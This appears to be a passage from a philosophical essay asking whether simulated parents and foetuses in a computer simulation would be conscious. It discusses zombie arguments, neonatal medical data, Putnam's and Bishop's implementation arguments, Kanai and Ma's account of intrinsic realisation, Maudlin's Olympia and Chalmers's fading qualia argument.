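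Another puzzle is how people could know their own minds. A person smells coffee and says that she loves the smell, and her zombie twin says the same for the same physical reasons. If the only difference between them is an experience with no physical effects, it's odd that she can know about it and remember it. Chalmers replies that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, so an experience need not cause anything for them to know about it. Robert Kirk objects that attending to an experience and remembering it are causal processes, and that an experience without effects can't take part in them. Chalmers's reply looks weak for memory, since remembering something normally requires it to have left a trace.

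Many physicalists accept the first step and reject the second. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water that isn't H<sub>2</sub>O, but there couldn't be any, because water *is* H<sub>2</sub>O. Pain might likewise be a brain process, even if nobody could work that out by reasoning alone. Chalmers answers with a more careful account of possibility, and concludes that either the argument succeeds or Russellian monism is true.

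Keith Frankish and others reverse the argument with "anti-zombies", copies of us that are conscious purely because of the physical facts. These seem conceivable too, so by the argument's second step they are possible. But zombies and anti-zombies share the same physical facts, and those facts can't be both sufficient and insufficient for consciousness. Chalmers's best reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable, but a critic will then ask why zombies are conceivable if anti-zombies are not.

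The dispute over whether zombies are possible has less to do with the simulated parents than it seems to, because a zombie has to match a person in every physical respect and a simulated mother consists of states of a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicalists think a merely functional copy of a person could lack experience. They can deny both that zombies are possible and that the simulated mother feels anything. Kanai and Ma similarly distinguish duplicating a brain, which a simulation never does, from realising the organisation that consciousness depends on. They think the organisation is what counts.

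The possibility of zombies wouldn't show that she feels nothing, either. Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, says in a reply to a review by John Searle that zombies are logically possible but that the laws of nature rule them out. He thinks the laws linking experience to physical processes give the same experiences to any two beings in our world with the same functional organisation, whether it's in neurons or silicon. On this view, the simulated mother would feel grief if the machine had the functional organisation of a grieving brain.

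### Physics that no program can compute

All these predictions assume that a computer can calculate what the physics of a living body does. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think it can't. They propose that consciousness comes from quantum events in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, and that these events follow laws no algorithm can compute. Penrose's evidence is human mathematical insight, which he thinks isn't algorithmic. If they're right, a program could imitate a brain for a while, but its behaviour would gradually diverge from the brain's. The difference would presumably appear when a simulated mathematician tried to understand a proof, but there is no obvious reason it would stop a simulated newborn from breathing.

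Bishop and Nasuto, who also reject computational theories of mind, call Penrose's proposal highly contested. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, doesn't believe it. He thinks the deepest discoveries about quantum gravity suggest that a computer could simulate the universe to any accuracy, at least in terms of probabilities. He adds that if physics were uncomputable, a larger universe with its own uncomputable physics could still simulate ours. Penrose's view would therefore rule out simulations run on an ordinary digital computer, but not every possible simulated world.

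Drift by itself wouldn't be good evidence for Penrose. Small rounding errors can grow in any simulation of a complicated system, so a simulated foetus might soon kick at different times from its original and still be perfectly healthy. A failure that happens the same way every time would be more interesting. If every simulated pregnancy ended in stillbirth, that would be such a failure, but a bug in the code for the lungs could also cause it.

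### What keeps a newborn alive

Medicine has no cases of otherwise healthy infants who lack a mind. The nearest comparisons are newborns exposed to anaesthetic and newborns missing most of their brain.

When a mother has a caesarean under general anaesthetic, some of the drug can reach the baby. *The impact of general anesthesia on the outcomes of preterm infants* (2024) compares very premature infants born this way with others whose mothers had an anaesthetic that numbed only part of the body. Doctors give a newborn an Apgar score out of ten for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. After adjustment for differences such as birthweight and emergency surgery, the odds of a score of seven or below were 6.3 times as high in the general anaesthetic group at one minute, and 4.5 times as high at five minutes. The odds of needing a breathing tube in the delivery room were 3.1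 times as high. There was no clear difference in the odds of death, which were 0.82 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.51.

These infants were more often limp and slow to breathe, but they weren't clearly more likely to die. *Association of the dose of maternal general anaesthesia during Caesarean delivery* (Singh, Klumpner and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors use general anaesthesia in emergencies. Some of the babies were therefore already in trouble, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anaesthetic. *A retrospective analysis of maternal complications and newborn outcomes of general anesthesia* (2022) found that prematurity had the strongest link to low Apgar scores, followed by complications of pregnancy and then the anaesthetic. Anaesthetics can also weaken breathing directly, and an Apgar score doesn't measure whether a baby is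 conscious.

Anencephaly is a more drastic case, in which the foetus develops without most of its brain and skull. *Is 'viability' viable?* (2020) describes stillbirth as a common outcome and says that those born alive don't survive long. But many are born alive. A table in *Anencephaly* (2012) that excludes terminated pregnancies lists 33 live births and 20 stillbirths. *Long-term survival of children born with congenital anomalies* (2020) found four studies of infants born alive with anencephaly, in which between 0 and 7.3 per cent survived for a year.

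*A General and Particular History of Anomalies of Organization*, a nineteenth-century review of a treatise by Saint-Hilaire, mentions one anencephalic infant that moved in several directions and lived for seven hours, and another that lived for 21 hours and took some nourishment. The heart has its own pacemaker, and the brainstem controls breathing. Anencephalic infants often have at least part of the brainstem. These cases show that a newborn can breathe and move without most of its brain. They don't prove that such infants feel nothing, and one of the old reports even mentions "evident signs of sensibility".

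If the loss of most of the brain causes stillbirth in 20 cases out of 53, the chance of ten stillbirths in a row is about one in 17,000. It would be strange if a foetus that lacked only a mind, with its brain and lungs intact, were more likely to be stillborn than one missing most of its brain. An infant without a mind would more plausibly be alive but unresponsive. It might breathe, and perhaps swallow, but never look at a face. The simulated foetuses also grew and kicked for months before they died. If they had no minds, they presumably never had them, so something else must explain why they died when they did.

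### An example with numbers

Even so, a stillbirth in every pregnancy is some evidence, and Bayes' theorem can be used to work out how much. The calculation starts with a probability for each explanation and multiplies it by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the final probabilities add up to one. The starting probabilities here are invented.

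Suppose there is a 0.60 chance that the programmers made a modelling error, such as a wrong value in the lungs. An error could have many effects other than killing every infant, so the chance that every infant is stillborn, given an error, is 0.5. Suppose also that there is a 0.05 chance that living things need some extra factor, as the vitalists of earlier centuries believed, and that no program supplies it. In that case, the chance that every infant is stillborn is 0.9. The remaining 0.35 is the chance that the model is complete, in which case at least some infants would live.

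| Explanation | Before | Chance that all are stillborn | Product | After | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling error | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 87% | 40% |
| Missing life-giving factor | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 13% | 60% |
| Complete model | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 0.345, so the probability that somebody made a mistake is 0.300 divided by 0.345, or 87 per cent. The stillbirths also raise the probability of the missing factor, but only from 5 to 13 per cent.

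Now suppose an independent team audits the code and finds nothing wrong. The team would miss a real error one time in ten, so the 0.300 for an error falls to 0.030. If the missing factor is to blame, there is no error to find, so its 0.045 stays the same. The new total is 0.075, which makes the probability 40 per cent for an error and 60 per cent for the missing factor.

That is a big change, and it depends heavily on how good the audit is. If the team would miss half of all errors, which seems more realistic for a program of this size, an error is still the most likely explanation, at 77 per cent. The parents are also alive in the same simulation, so the factor would have to be something that newborns need and adults don't. That is a good reason to start with a probability below 0.05 for it.

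The 60 per cent is the probability that the infants' bodies lacked something they needed to live, not the probability that the infants felt nothing. That missing factor might have nothing to do with experience, and a modelling error in the lungs could kill an infant that had been sentient for weeks.

### If the infants live

Suppose instead that at least some of the infants are born healthy. The probability of this is 0.5 if there is a modelling error, 0.1 if a life-giving factor is missing, and 1 if the model is complete. By the same arithmetic, the probability that a factor is missing falls from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Healthy births are therefore good evidence that a program can supply everything a body needs to live.

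Healthy births would not show whether a complete model's infants can feel. Suppose the 35 per cent probability of a complete model is split equally between functionalism, on which the infants can feel, and its denial, on which nobody in the simulation feels anything. Healthy births are certain on both views, so each rises from 17.5 to about 27 per cent, only because the other explanations have become less likely. Somebody who began by thinking functionalism three times as likely as its denial should still think so after a million healthy births.

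## When a computer really carries out a computation

Computational functionalists expect a simulated infant to have experiences only if the machine really carries out the right computation. A computer is a physical object with changing voltages, and a computation is an abstract set of states with rules for moving between them. Philosophers call the relation between the two *implementation*. If almost anything can implement almost any computation, functionalists will have to accept that even rocks have experiences such as grief.

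### How a rock could run a program

On the simplest account, a physical system implements a computation if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that both follow the same sequence. Suppose a program for a very crude infant cycles through three states in order, "asleep", "hungry" and "crying", spending one minute in each. A rock's temperature and the vibrations of its atoms never repeat exactly, so the rock is in a slightly different physical state in each of the first six minutes after noon.

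We can call those states r1 to r6, and label r1 and r4 "asleep", r2 and r5 "hungry", and r3 and r6 "crying". Under these labels, the rock goes from asleep to hungry to crying and then repeats the cycle, exactly as the program requires, so by the simple account it has run the program. With other labels, the same six states could represent the first six moves of a game of chess.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the general version of this argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Putnam assumed that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Each step of a program can therefore be matched to a new physical state. He concluded that every ordinary object implements every program that has a finite number of states and takes no input. John Searle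 similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. Putnam was attacking his own earlier view, computational functionalism, which Bishop and Nasuto point out he had done more than any other philosopher to establish.

### Dancing with pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop turned Putnam's result into an argument against conscious machines. Suppose a simulated mother hears the doctor's news, and the program running during that minute is sufficient for grief. A technician records every input and state. Somebody can then label the states of the rock so that it goes through the same sequence, which means the rock must have grieved too. By the same reasoning, every rock, river and cloud must have had every experience that a program can produce. Bishop called the argument "dancing with pixies", because it would fill the world with tiny invisible minds.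 He thinks this is absurd, and in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* he concludes that computation can't produce sensation unless we accept a very strange kind of panpsychism.

Some people would accept panpsychism. The blog Conscious Entities notes that they could take Bishop's argument as one more reason to be panpsychists, and that he says little about why they shouldn't.

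The argument can also rest on a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the claim that, over a finite time, every open physical system goes through the *trace* of a program, the sequence of states the program passes through on one particular run. This is much easier to establish, but it's less obvious that going through the trace is the same as running the program.

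### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers argues that a rock doesn't run a program just because someone can label its states to match the program's. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock would have cooled a little and entered a state that nobody had labelled. The labels fit what the rock did, but they don't guarantee what it would have done in other conditions. A program also specifies what happens in situations that may never come up. A program that simulates an infant, for example, might have the rule "if crying and somebody feeds it, fall asleep; otherwise keep crying". A rock can't follow that rule, because trying to feed it wouldn't move it from the state labelled "crying" to the one labelled "asleep". Chalmers compares a system that can only take one course to a wind-up toy, or to a videotape of his life.

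Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's other settings provide states for the parts of the program that this run didn't reach. Chalmers proves that any such object implements every program that takes no input, and he thinks most physical objects contain something that works as a clock and a dial.

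For programs with inputs, the object also needs a memory that records everything it has received so far. It then implements every program with the same outward behaviour as itself. Suppose one program outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero whatever the answer. By the definition so far, a machine that only ever outputs zero is, oddly, also testing for primes if it has a dial and a list of its inputs.

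Chalmers blames the definition, which treats a machine's state as undivided. The state of a brain has billions of parts, and what each part does next depends on some of the others. He therefore describes computations whose states have separate components. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the computation specifies for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

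Faking such a computation is very hard because every region would have to store a record of what had been in all the others. A fake with three regions would therefore triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. A fake brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second. Chalmers admits that these enormous fakes would still satisfy his definition, and he considers this a flaw. He also worries that the definition excludes some genuine computers, because many of them move data from one memory location to another while a program runs.

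This reply is convincing against the rock, but Bishop doubts that unused possibilities can matter to experience. Conscious Entities describes his example of two robots that run the same program on the same inputs, except that an engineer has removed from one copy the code for branches it won't take. The robots do the same things, and it would be strange if only one were conscious because of code that never ran. The blog answers that even the stripped program has to test conditions, which rocks don't do by chance. So the example doesn't revive the pixies argument, though the role of the unused code remains a puzzle.

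### Which groupings to allow

Chalmers requires the parts of the machine to affect one another in the right way, but he says less about how to find the parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use recent mathematics of cause and effect to make this more precise. Their test compares two ways of reaching a prediction. An experimenter can change something inside the machine, let it run, and translate the result into the terms of the abstract computation. Or she can translate the change first and run the abstract computation with it. If the machine implements the computation, both routes must give the same answer for every permitted change. In symbols,

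*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>),

where *L* is the machine, *H* is the computation, *i* is a change to the machine, *ω*(*i*) is the matching change to the computation, and *τ* translates the machine's states into the computation's. Geiger and colleagues call this condition "no computation without abstraction".

One example is a test for young children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, which they are if both match or neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces count as alike, because both pairs match. The natural method is to judge each pair and then compare the judgements. Researchers trained an artificial neural network on a version of the task and looked for this method inside it. They couldn't find it in individual neurons or groups of neurons, but they did find it in weighted mixtures of neurons,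 which amounts to rotating the axes on which they plotted the network's activity. Someone applying a rule that allowed only simple groupings would wrongly conclude that this network doesn't use the method.

However, something like Putnam's result still holds if the groupings are unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a network gives the right answers to a task, is big enough, and roughly preserves information from layer to layer, it implements *every* algorithm for that task under some translation. The translations can be extremely contrived, and the researchers struggled to find them in experiments even though they knew the translations existed.

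Geiger and colleagues accept even a contrived translation when a scientist wants to explain one well-defined piece of behaviour, because it gives her some real control over the network. If she wants to predict what the network will do with new kinds of input, she needs groupings that are native to the way it works, and these may differ between brains and machines. This is a sensible policy for explaining behaviour, but it's hard to apply to experience, because whether a simulated mother feels grief presumably doesn't depend on what a scientist wants to predict about her. A functionalist needs a restriction on translations that comes from the machine itself.

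### Kanai and Ma's four relations

Kanai and Ma try to provide one by separating four relations that people often run together when they call something a simulated brain.

*External simulation* is simulation in the ordinary sense. It depends on an observer's interpretation, since the same stored number could represent a nerve cell's voltage or a bank balance. *Implementation* requires that the machine would still have followed the computation's rules if its inputs had been different or it had been disturbed. *Intrinsic realisation* also requires the states to be the machine's own, meaning real divisions within it that affect what it does next. *Duplication* also requires reproducing the original's physical make-up, so only something with cells and membranes could duplicate a brain. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation but not duplication.

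They set several conditions for a way of grouping a machine's physical states to belong to the machine itself. Physical causes inside the machine must move it from one group to the next. Disturbances must have regular effects. The current group and the input must together determine the next group. None of this may depend on what anyone calls the groups.

The condition about names helps answer an example that Bishop and Nasuto use to argue that computation depends on an observer. An electronic gate outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise 0. It computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true". Swapping the names doesn't change which voltages depend on which, and for Kanai and Ma only that pattern matters. Critics such as Alexander Lerchner, who thinks computation always needs a conscious "mapmaker" to interpret it, would deny that the pattern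 is a computation.

### Four machines with the same output

Kanai and Ma illustrate their idea with a system that has only two variables, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1, and follows the rule

*x*′ = *y*, *y*′ = *x* XOR *u*.

The new *x* is the old *y*. The new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*. Kanai and Ma don't suggest that this system is conscious.

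Suppose it starts with both variables at 0 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. At the first step *x* becomes 0 and *y* becomes 0 XOR 1, which is 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if somebody holds *y* at 1 from step 2 onwards.

| Step | Input *u* | *x*, *y* in the ordinary run | *x*, *y* with *y* stuck at 1 from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
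| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | – | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An engineer could build at least four machines that produce the ordinary output, 0 0 1 0 1 1. A *recurrent* machine has one memory cell for *x* and one for *y*, and overwrites both at every step. An *unfolded* circuit has a new pair of cells for each step, so signals only move forwards, and the engineer must decide in advance how many steps it can run. A *lookup table* stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. There are 32 such series for five inputs and about 10<sup>301</sup> for a thousand. A *recording* stores the output of one run.

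| Machine | Ordinary run | First input changed to 0 | *y* stuck at 1 from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Unfolded circuit | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 if one cell sticks |
| Lookup table | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | has no *y* |
| Recording | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | has no *y* |

Changing an input distinguishes the recording from the recurrent machine, but no input distinguishes the lookup table or the unfolded circuit from it, provided the run isn't too long. To tell them apart, an engineer has to interfere with their internal parts. The lookup table has no part that does the job of *y*. The unfolded circuit has a different *y* cell for each step, so holding the step 2 cell at one value doesn't hold the later ones, and the output goes wrong at step 5. To copy the effect of a single stuck cell in the recurrent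 machine, the engineer would have to hold the later *y* cells too.

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma defined a machine's states entirely by the outputs they would produce for every possible series of inputs. By that definition, the recurrent machine, the unfolded circuit and the lookup table are all equivalent. They now think this definition misses something that may matter for consciousness, so they include internal changes and measurements in the comparison. Only the recurrent machine then matches the original system.

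This also lets Kanai and Ma answer the "unfolding argument", which other researchers have used against theories that tie consciousness to feedback loops. The argument is that a circuit without loops can produce the same behaviour as one with loops, so no behavioural experiment could show that the loops matter. Kanai and Ma reply that the two circuits match only in their outward behaviour. That's true, but the internal difference in their example is quite small. If somebody flips *y* for a single step, the recurrent machine and the unfolded circuit respond identically. They differ in that only the recurrent machine has one lasting part that plays the role of *y* throughout, and Kanai and Ma leave open whether that makes any difference to experience.

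### The preservation theorem

A system's intrinsic organisation consists of its own states, how these change, and how the system would respond to every relevant input and disturbance. A machine realises a conscious brain's organisation if there is a one-to-one match between their states, inputs, possible disturbances and possible measurements that preserves all these relations. If the brain's organisation includes the body or the surroundings, the machine needs counterparts of those as well.

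Now let *Q* be a conscious property, such as feeling grief, and assume that it depends only on this organisation, so that *Q* = *F*(*K*) for some rule *F* that gives the same result for any two matching organisations. The theorem is that

if *K*(*M*) matches *K*(*B*), then *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*).

The proof takes two lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, as Kanai and Ma readily acknowledge. Anyone who thinks that grief also depends on metabolism will reject the assumption or insist on including the metabolism in *K*. The theorem shows that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, calling a machine a simulation isn't a reason to deny that it is conscious, but it doesn't show that consciousness is computational.

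No computer will match a brain exactly, so the argument also has an approximate version. If the two organisations differ by less than *ε*, and a small difference in organisation never changes experience by more than *L* times that difference, then the experiences differ by less than *L* × *ε*. With *L* = 2 and *ε* = 0.01, the experiences differ by less than 0.02. But nobody knows how to measure either kind of difference for a brain, and *L* might be enormous. Kanai and Ma work out the details only for systems that have a finite number of states and change in discrete steps without randomness, which doesn't describe living tissue well.

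Kanai and Ma demand that critics say what a simulated brain lacks, which is fair to ask of anyone whose whole argument is that simulated water isn't wet. But anyone who believes that the simulated mother grieves has just as much to prove, because they must show that the hardware has the matching organisation. Kanai and Ma say it's an open question whether an ordinary computer running a stored program could have it. Such a computer fetches the numbers for one neuron after another from memory, so it isn't obvious that its parts are the simulated neurons rather than the processors and memory cells, which integrated information theorists choose as the units.

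### The choice of grain

The same machine can meet Kanai and Ma's conditions at several levels of detail, and their theory doesn't specify which level matters for consciousness. If a detailed simulation of an infant's nervous system behaves regularly enough, it has the same organisation as the crude three-state infant program at the level of being asleep, hungry or crying, but the two have almost nothing in common at the level of neurons. If the coarse level is the one that matters, the theorem implies that the two infants are equally conscious, which few people would believe. If the level that matters is neurons, or something smaller, the theorem doesn't apply to the crude program.

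Kanai and Ma answer that the theorem holds at whatever grain we choose. That is correct, but we then can't use the theorem alone to determine which simulated infants feel anything. They mention several measures that might identify the right grain, such as how strongly the states at each level determine what happens next, and they hope experiments guided by theories of consciousness will help. They also think a machine could have experiences at more than one grain at once.

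Chalmers similarly thinks that one computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs would probably have two minds. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir considers cases in which one physical system implements several automata at once, and thinks they count against the claim that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. On some theories, simulating a single mother might therefore produce several minds.

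### Olympia and the idle machinery

Bishop used a stripped-down robot to raise the problem of code that never runs. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) had already developed a more careful version of the problem by looking for the least active machine that could run a given program.

He begins with Klara, a clockwork machine running a program that is supposedly sufficient for a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 when full and a 0 when empty. On one run, Klara goes to certain troughs in a certain order, filling some and emptying others.

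Another machine, Olympia, does all this with hardly any machinery. Maudlin puts the troughs in the order Klara visited them, and where Klara returned to a trough, he adds a duplicate connected to the original by a pipe. An arm then moves along the row from left to right, filling the troughs that should be full with a hose and knocking out the plugs of those that should be empty. The arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so Olympia isn't computing anything interesting, and a computational functionalist would say that it has no toothache.

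Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and connects each float by a chain to a copy of Klara, held still by a block of wood between its gears. If the water in a trough is at the wrong level, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over at the right point in the program. Olympia now responds correctly to every possible input, so by the usual definition it runs the program. But on the original run the water levels are all as expected, so no float moves and no gears turn in any of the copies.

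So the arm without the copies has no toothache and the arm with them has one, although the same things happen in both cases. This conflicts with a principle that Maudlin thinks is hard to give up, that what someone experiences at a time depends on the physical activity going on at that time. He imagines slipping a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. The copies would now jam if they had to start, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache should stop, even though the metal never touches anything. In another version, the chains slowly rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks, and it's hard to believe that a toothache would end at that moment.

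The same thing could happen in a brain. If a surgeon cut a connection between two neurons that stayed silent throughout a headache, she would change what the brain would have done in other circumstances, but few people would expect the headache to change.

Maudlin allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, as long as the right causes were actually at work in it. He argues against the claim that running a program is sufficient for consciousness. Klein (2019) connects Olympia with arguments like Putnam's, on which any sufficiently complex object implements any computation. Together, the two arguments seem to leave functionalists with a dilemma. If what a system would have done in other circumstances doesn't matter, then even a rock can feel grief, but if it does matter, gears that never turn can affect whether a machine feels pain.

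A functionalist could reject Maudlin's principle and say that experience depends partly on what a system is disposed to do. Chalmers treats such dispositions as part of what a computation is, though he says that Maudlin's argument needs a full, separate discussion. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Hardcastle also says that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible.

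Kanai and Ma offer a third reply. They accept that unused possibilities matter, but only if they belong to parts that are also active in the actual run. In the recurrent machine, the cell for *y* would have responded differently to a different input, and it's also in use at every step. Olympia's spare copies could be taken away without changing anything that happens, so they don't count, and Olympia doesn't realise the program's organisation. (Kanai and Ma describe Olympia's arm as the idle part. In Maudlin's version the arm is the part that moves, and the copies of Klara are idle.)

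This deals with Olympia, but accepting it means conceding much of Maudlin's argument. He concludes that if minds need programs, the physical activity itself must support the program's unused possibilities, which is close to Kanai and Ma's requirement. Such a requirement also makes engineering details important. The Tokyo foetus model updates every neuron at every step, whether or not the neuron fires, so none of its neurons is idle in the way that Olympia's spare machines are. A programmer could save time by skipping any neuron whose voltage wasn't changing. The results would be identical, but some neurons would then be idle for long stretches, and it isn't clear whether they would still count as part of the computation.

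### A film, a table and a running model

A computer could produce the same simulated labour on a screen in three ways. It could play a film, look up responses in a table, or run a detailed model of the foetus's nervous system. In each case, an observer would see the midwife press on the mother's belly and the foetus kick.

The midwife's press has no effect on the film. If somebody made the film from an earlier run of the neural model, any discomfort the foetus felt occurred during that run. Replaying the film adds no more discomfort, but running the model again would, in Kanai and Ma's view, create a second instance of the process.

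With the table, the kick does depend on the midwife. The computer finds the entry for everything she has done so far, ending with this press, and shows the stored response. If she could do any of ten things each second, a table for one minute would need about 10<sup>60</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody will build a complete table, but it's a useful test of what a functionalist believes. A functionalist who cares only about inputs and outputs has to treat the table and the neural model alike, while one who cares about how the foetus produces the kick can treat them differently.

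In the neural model, the press changes the values for the touch sensors in the skin, which change the voltages of neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscles contract. Silencing one of those neurons changes the next kicks. Of the three models, only this one has parts that correspond to the foetus's neurons, so only it could realise their organisation. It still might not, if the hardware isn't suitable or if neurons are the wrong level of detail.

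Kochanski, in *On Not Simulating a Universe*, argues that running a simulation makes no difference to its inhabitants. The sum of two 80-digit numbers is the same whether or not anybody works it out, and a simulation is just a very long sum. If he were right, the mother's grief would not depend on there being a computer at all. Kochanski finds the consequences intolerable, and takes them as a reason to doubt that simulated beings exist in the way that we do. A functionalist can avoid these consequences by rejecting his claim that running the simulation makes no difference. A calculation may have a definite answer that nobody has found, but a computation is implemented only when a physical system goes through the steps. Kanai and Ma make the same point about a file containing a complete map of a brain's connections, which does nothing until a machine uses it.

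Programmers would probably mix these methods to save computing power. They might store the foetus's responses to the most common events and start the neural model only when something unusual happened. This would be a software version of Olympia. If the midwife did nothing unexpected, the foetus could kick for nine months and be stillborn without the neural model that was supposed to make it sentient ever running.

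## The functionalist case that a complete simulation would feel

If the programmers run the full neural model throughout every pregnancy and funeral, and the hardware really implements it, functionalists expect the simulated parents to feel grief. They also expect the infants to have felt, before birth, whatever biological foetuses feel at the same stage, which may be nothing. Their case rests partly on the variety of creatures that seem to feel pain, and partly on a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces somebody's neurons with computer chips.

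### Pain in different bodies

In the 1960s many philosophers thought that each kind of mental state was identical to a kind of brain state. Pain, for example, might just be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very different from ours. If so, pain can't be identical to a state that only human brains have. The idea that one kind of mental state can occur in many kinds of physical system is called *multiple realizability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it was a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states.

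Functionalists hold that a person's pain and an octopus's pain are both pain because they play the same role. Injury causes them, and they cause the animal to pull away, guard the wound and avoid the place in future. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, compare this with chess. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut in the sand or an icon on a screen, because its starting position and the moves it may make are what make it a pawn. The pawn on the screen is a real pawn, and if pain is also defined by its role, a simulated father who burns his hand could be in real pain.

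The octopus example gives functionalists only limited support, because octopuses and people both have living neurons. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale also argued in 1999 that the comparison is unfair, since philosophers describe pain roughly and brains in detail. If they described both roughly, the two brains would look alike as well, and if they described both in detail, the two pains would probably differ. The comparison with chess is also weak, because everyone agrees that the rules are all there is to being a pawn, whereas critics of functionalism think there is more to pain than its role. Multiple realizability is therefore a weak reason to think that chips could feel pain, though it is a good reason not to tie pain to human anatomy.

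### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses an argument specifically about chips to support his principle that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) The principle requires the organisation to be described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

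Chalmers imagines a person at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip. The chip detects the electrical signals and chemicals that reach it, calculates how the neuron would have responded, and sends out the same signals and chemicals. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can signal each other digitally, without chemicals. As the patch of chips grows, only the chips at its edges still handle chemicals, and eventually no neurons are left. At every stage the person cheers at the same moments and complains about the same headache. Chalmers calls the final system Robot, and a system about halfway through the process Joe.

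The *fading qualia* argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that Robot has the same functional organisation as the original person but no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each has one more chip than the one before, and all have the same functional organisation.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
4. It doesn't stop suddenly, because replacing a single neuron wouldn't switch off a whole field of vivid experience.
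5. If it fades, Joe sees a dull pink and feels only a twinge, but he judges that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing.
6. A conscious, rational being whose mind is working normally isn't that badly wrong about its own experience.
7. So Robot has experience after all.

Chalmers presents this as an argument about what is plausible, and says that it isn't a proof. Critics have attacked most of the premises.

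Searle rejects premise 5, that Joe would misjudge his experience. He imagines a patient who realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in her brain for this horrified thought to occur. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. This reply seems right, unless thoughts can vary independently of everything that happens in the brain.

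Searle also mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be conscious but completely paralysed. In his reply, Chalmers points out that a great deal happens inside these patients' heads that doesn't happen in an unconscious person's, so their functional organisation is different even though they behave the same way.

Block rejects premise 6. He thinks that Joe's mind is not working normally, because his introspection is misfiring (Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*). Chalmers says that Joe's mind works as well as the original person's because it has the same functional organisation, but the dispute is about whether that is enough. Some real people are also badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe is perfectly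 sensible.

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) reject premise 4, that experience can't stop suddenly. They suppose that the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>,

where *L* depends on the number of active neurons. If *L* is −0.1, vividness can settle at about 0.94. As *L* falls to −0.25, that level drops smoothly to about 0.71. Below −0.25, vividness has no positive level at which to settle, so it falls to zero. One neuron could therefore make all the difference. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think experience obeys this equation. Vividness would also pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, so there would still be a Joe with faded experience, if only for a moment.

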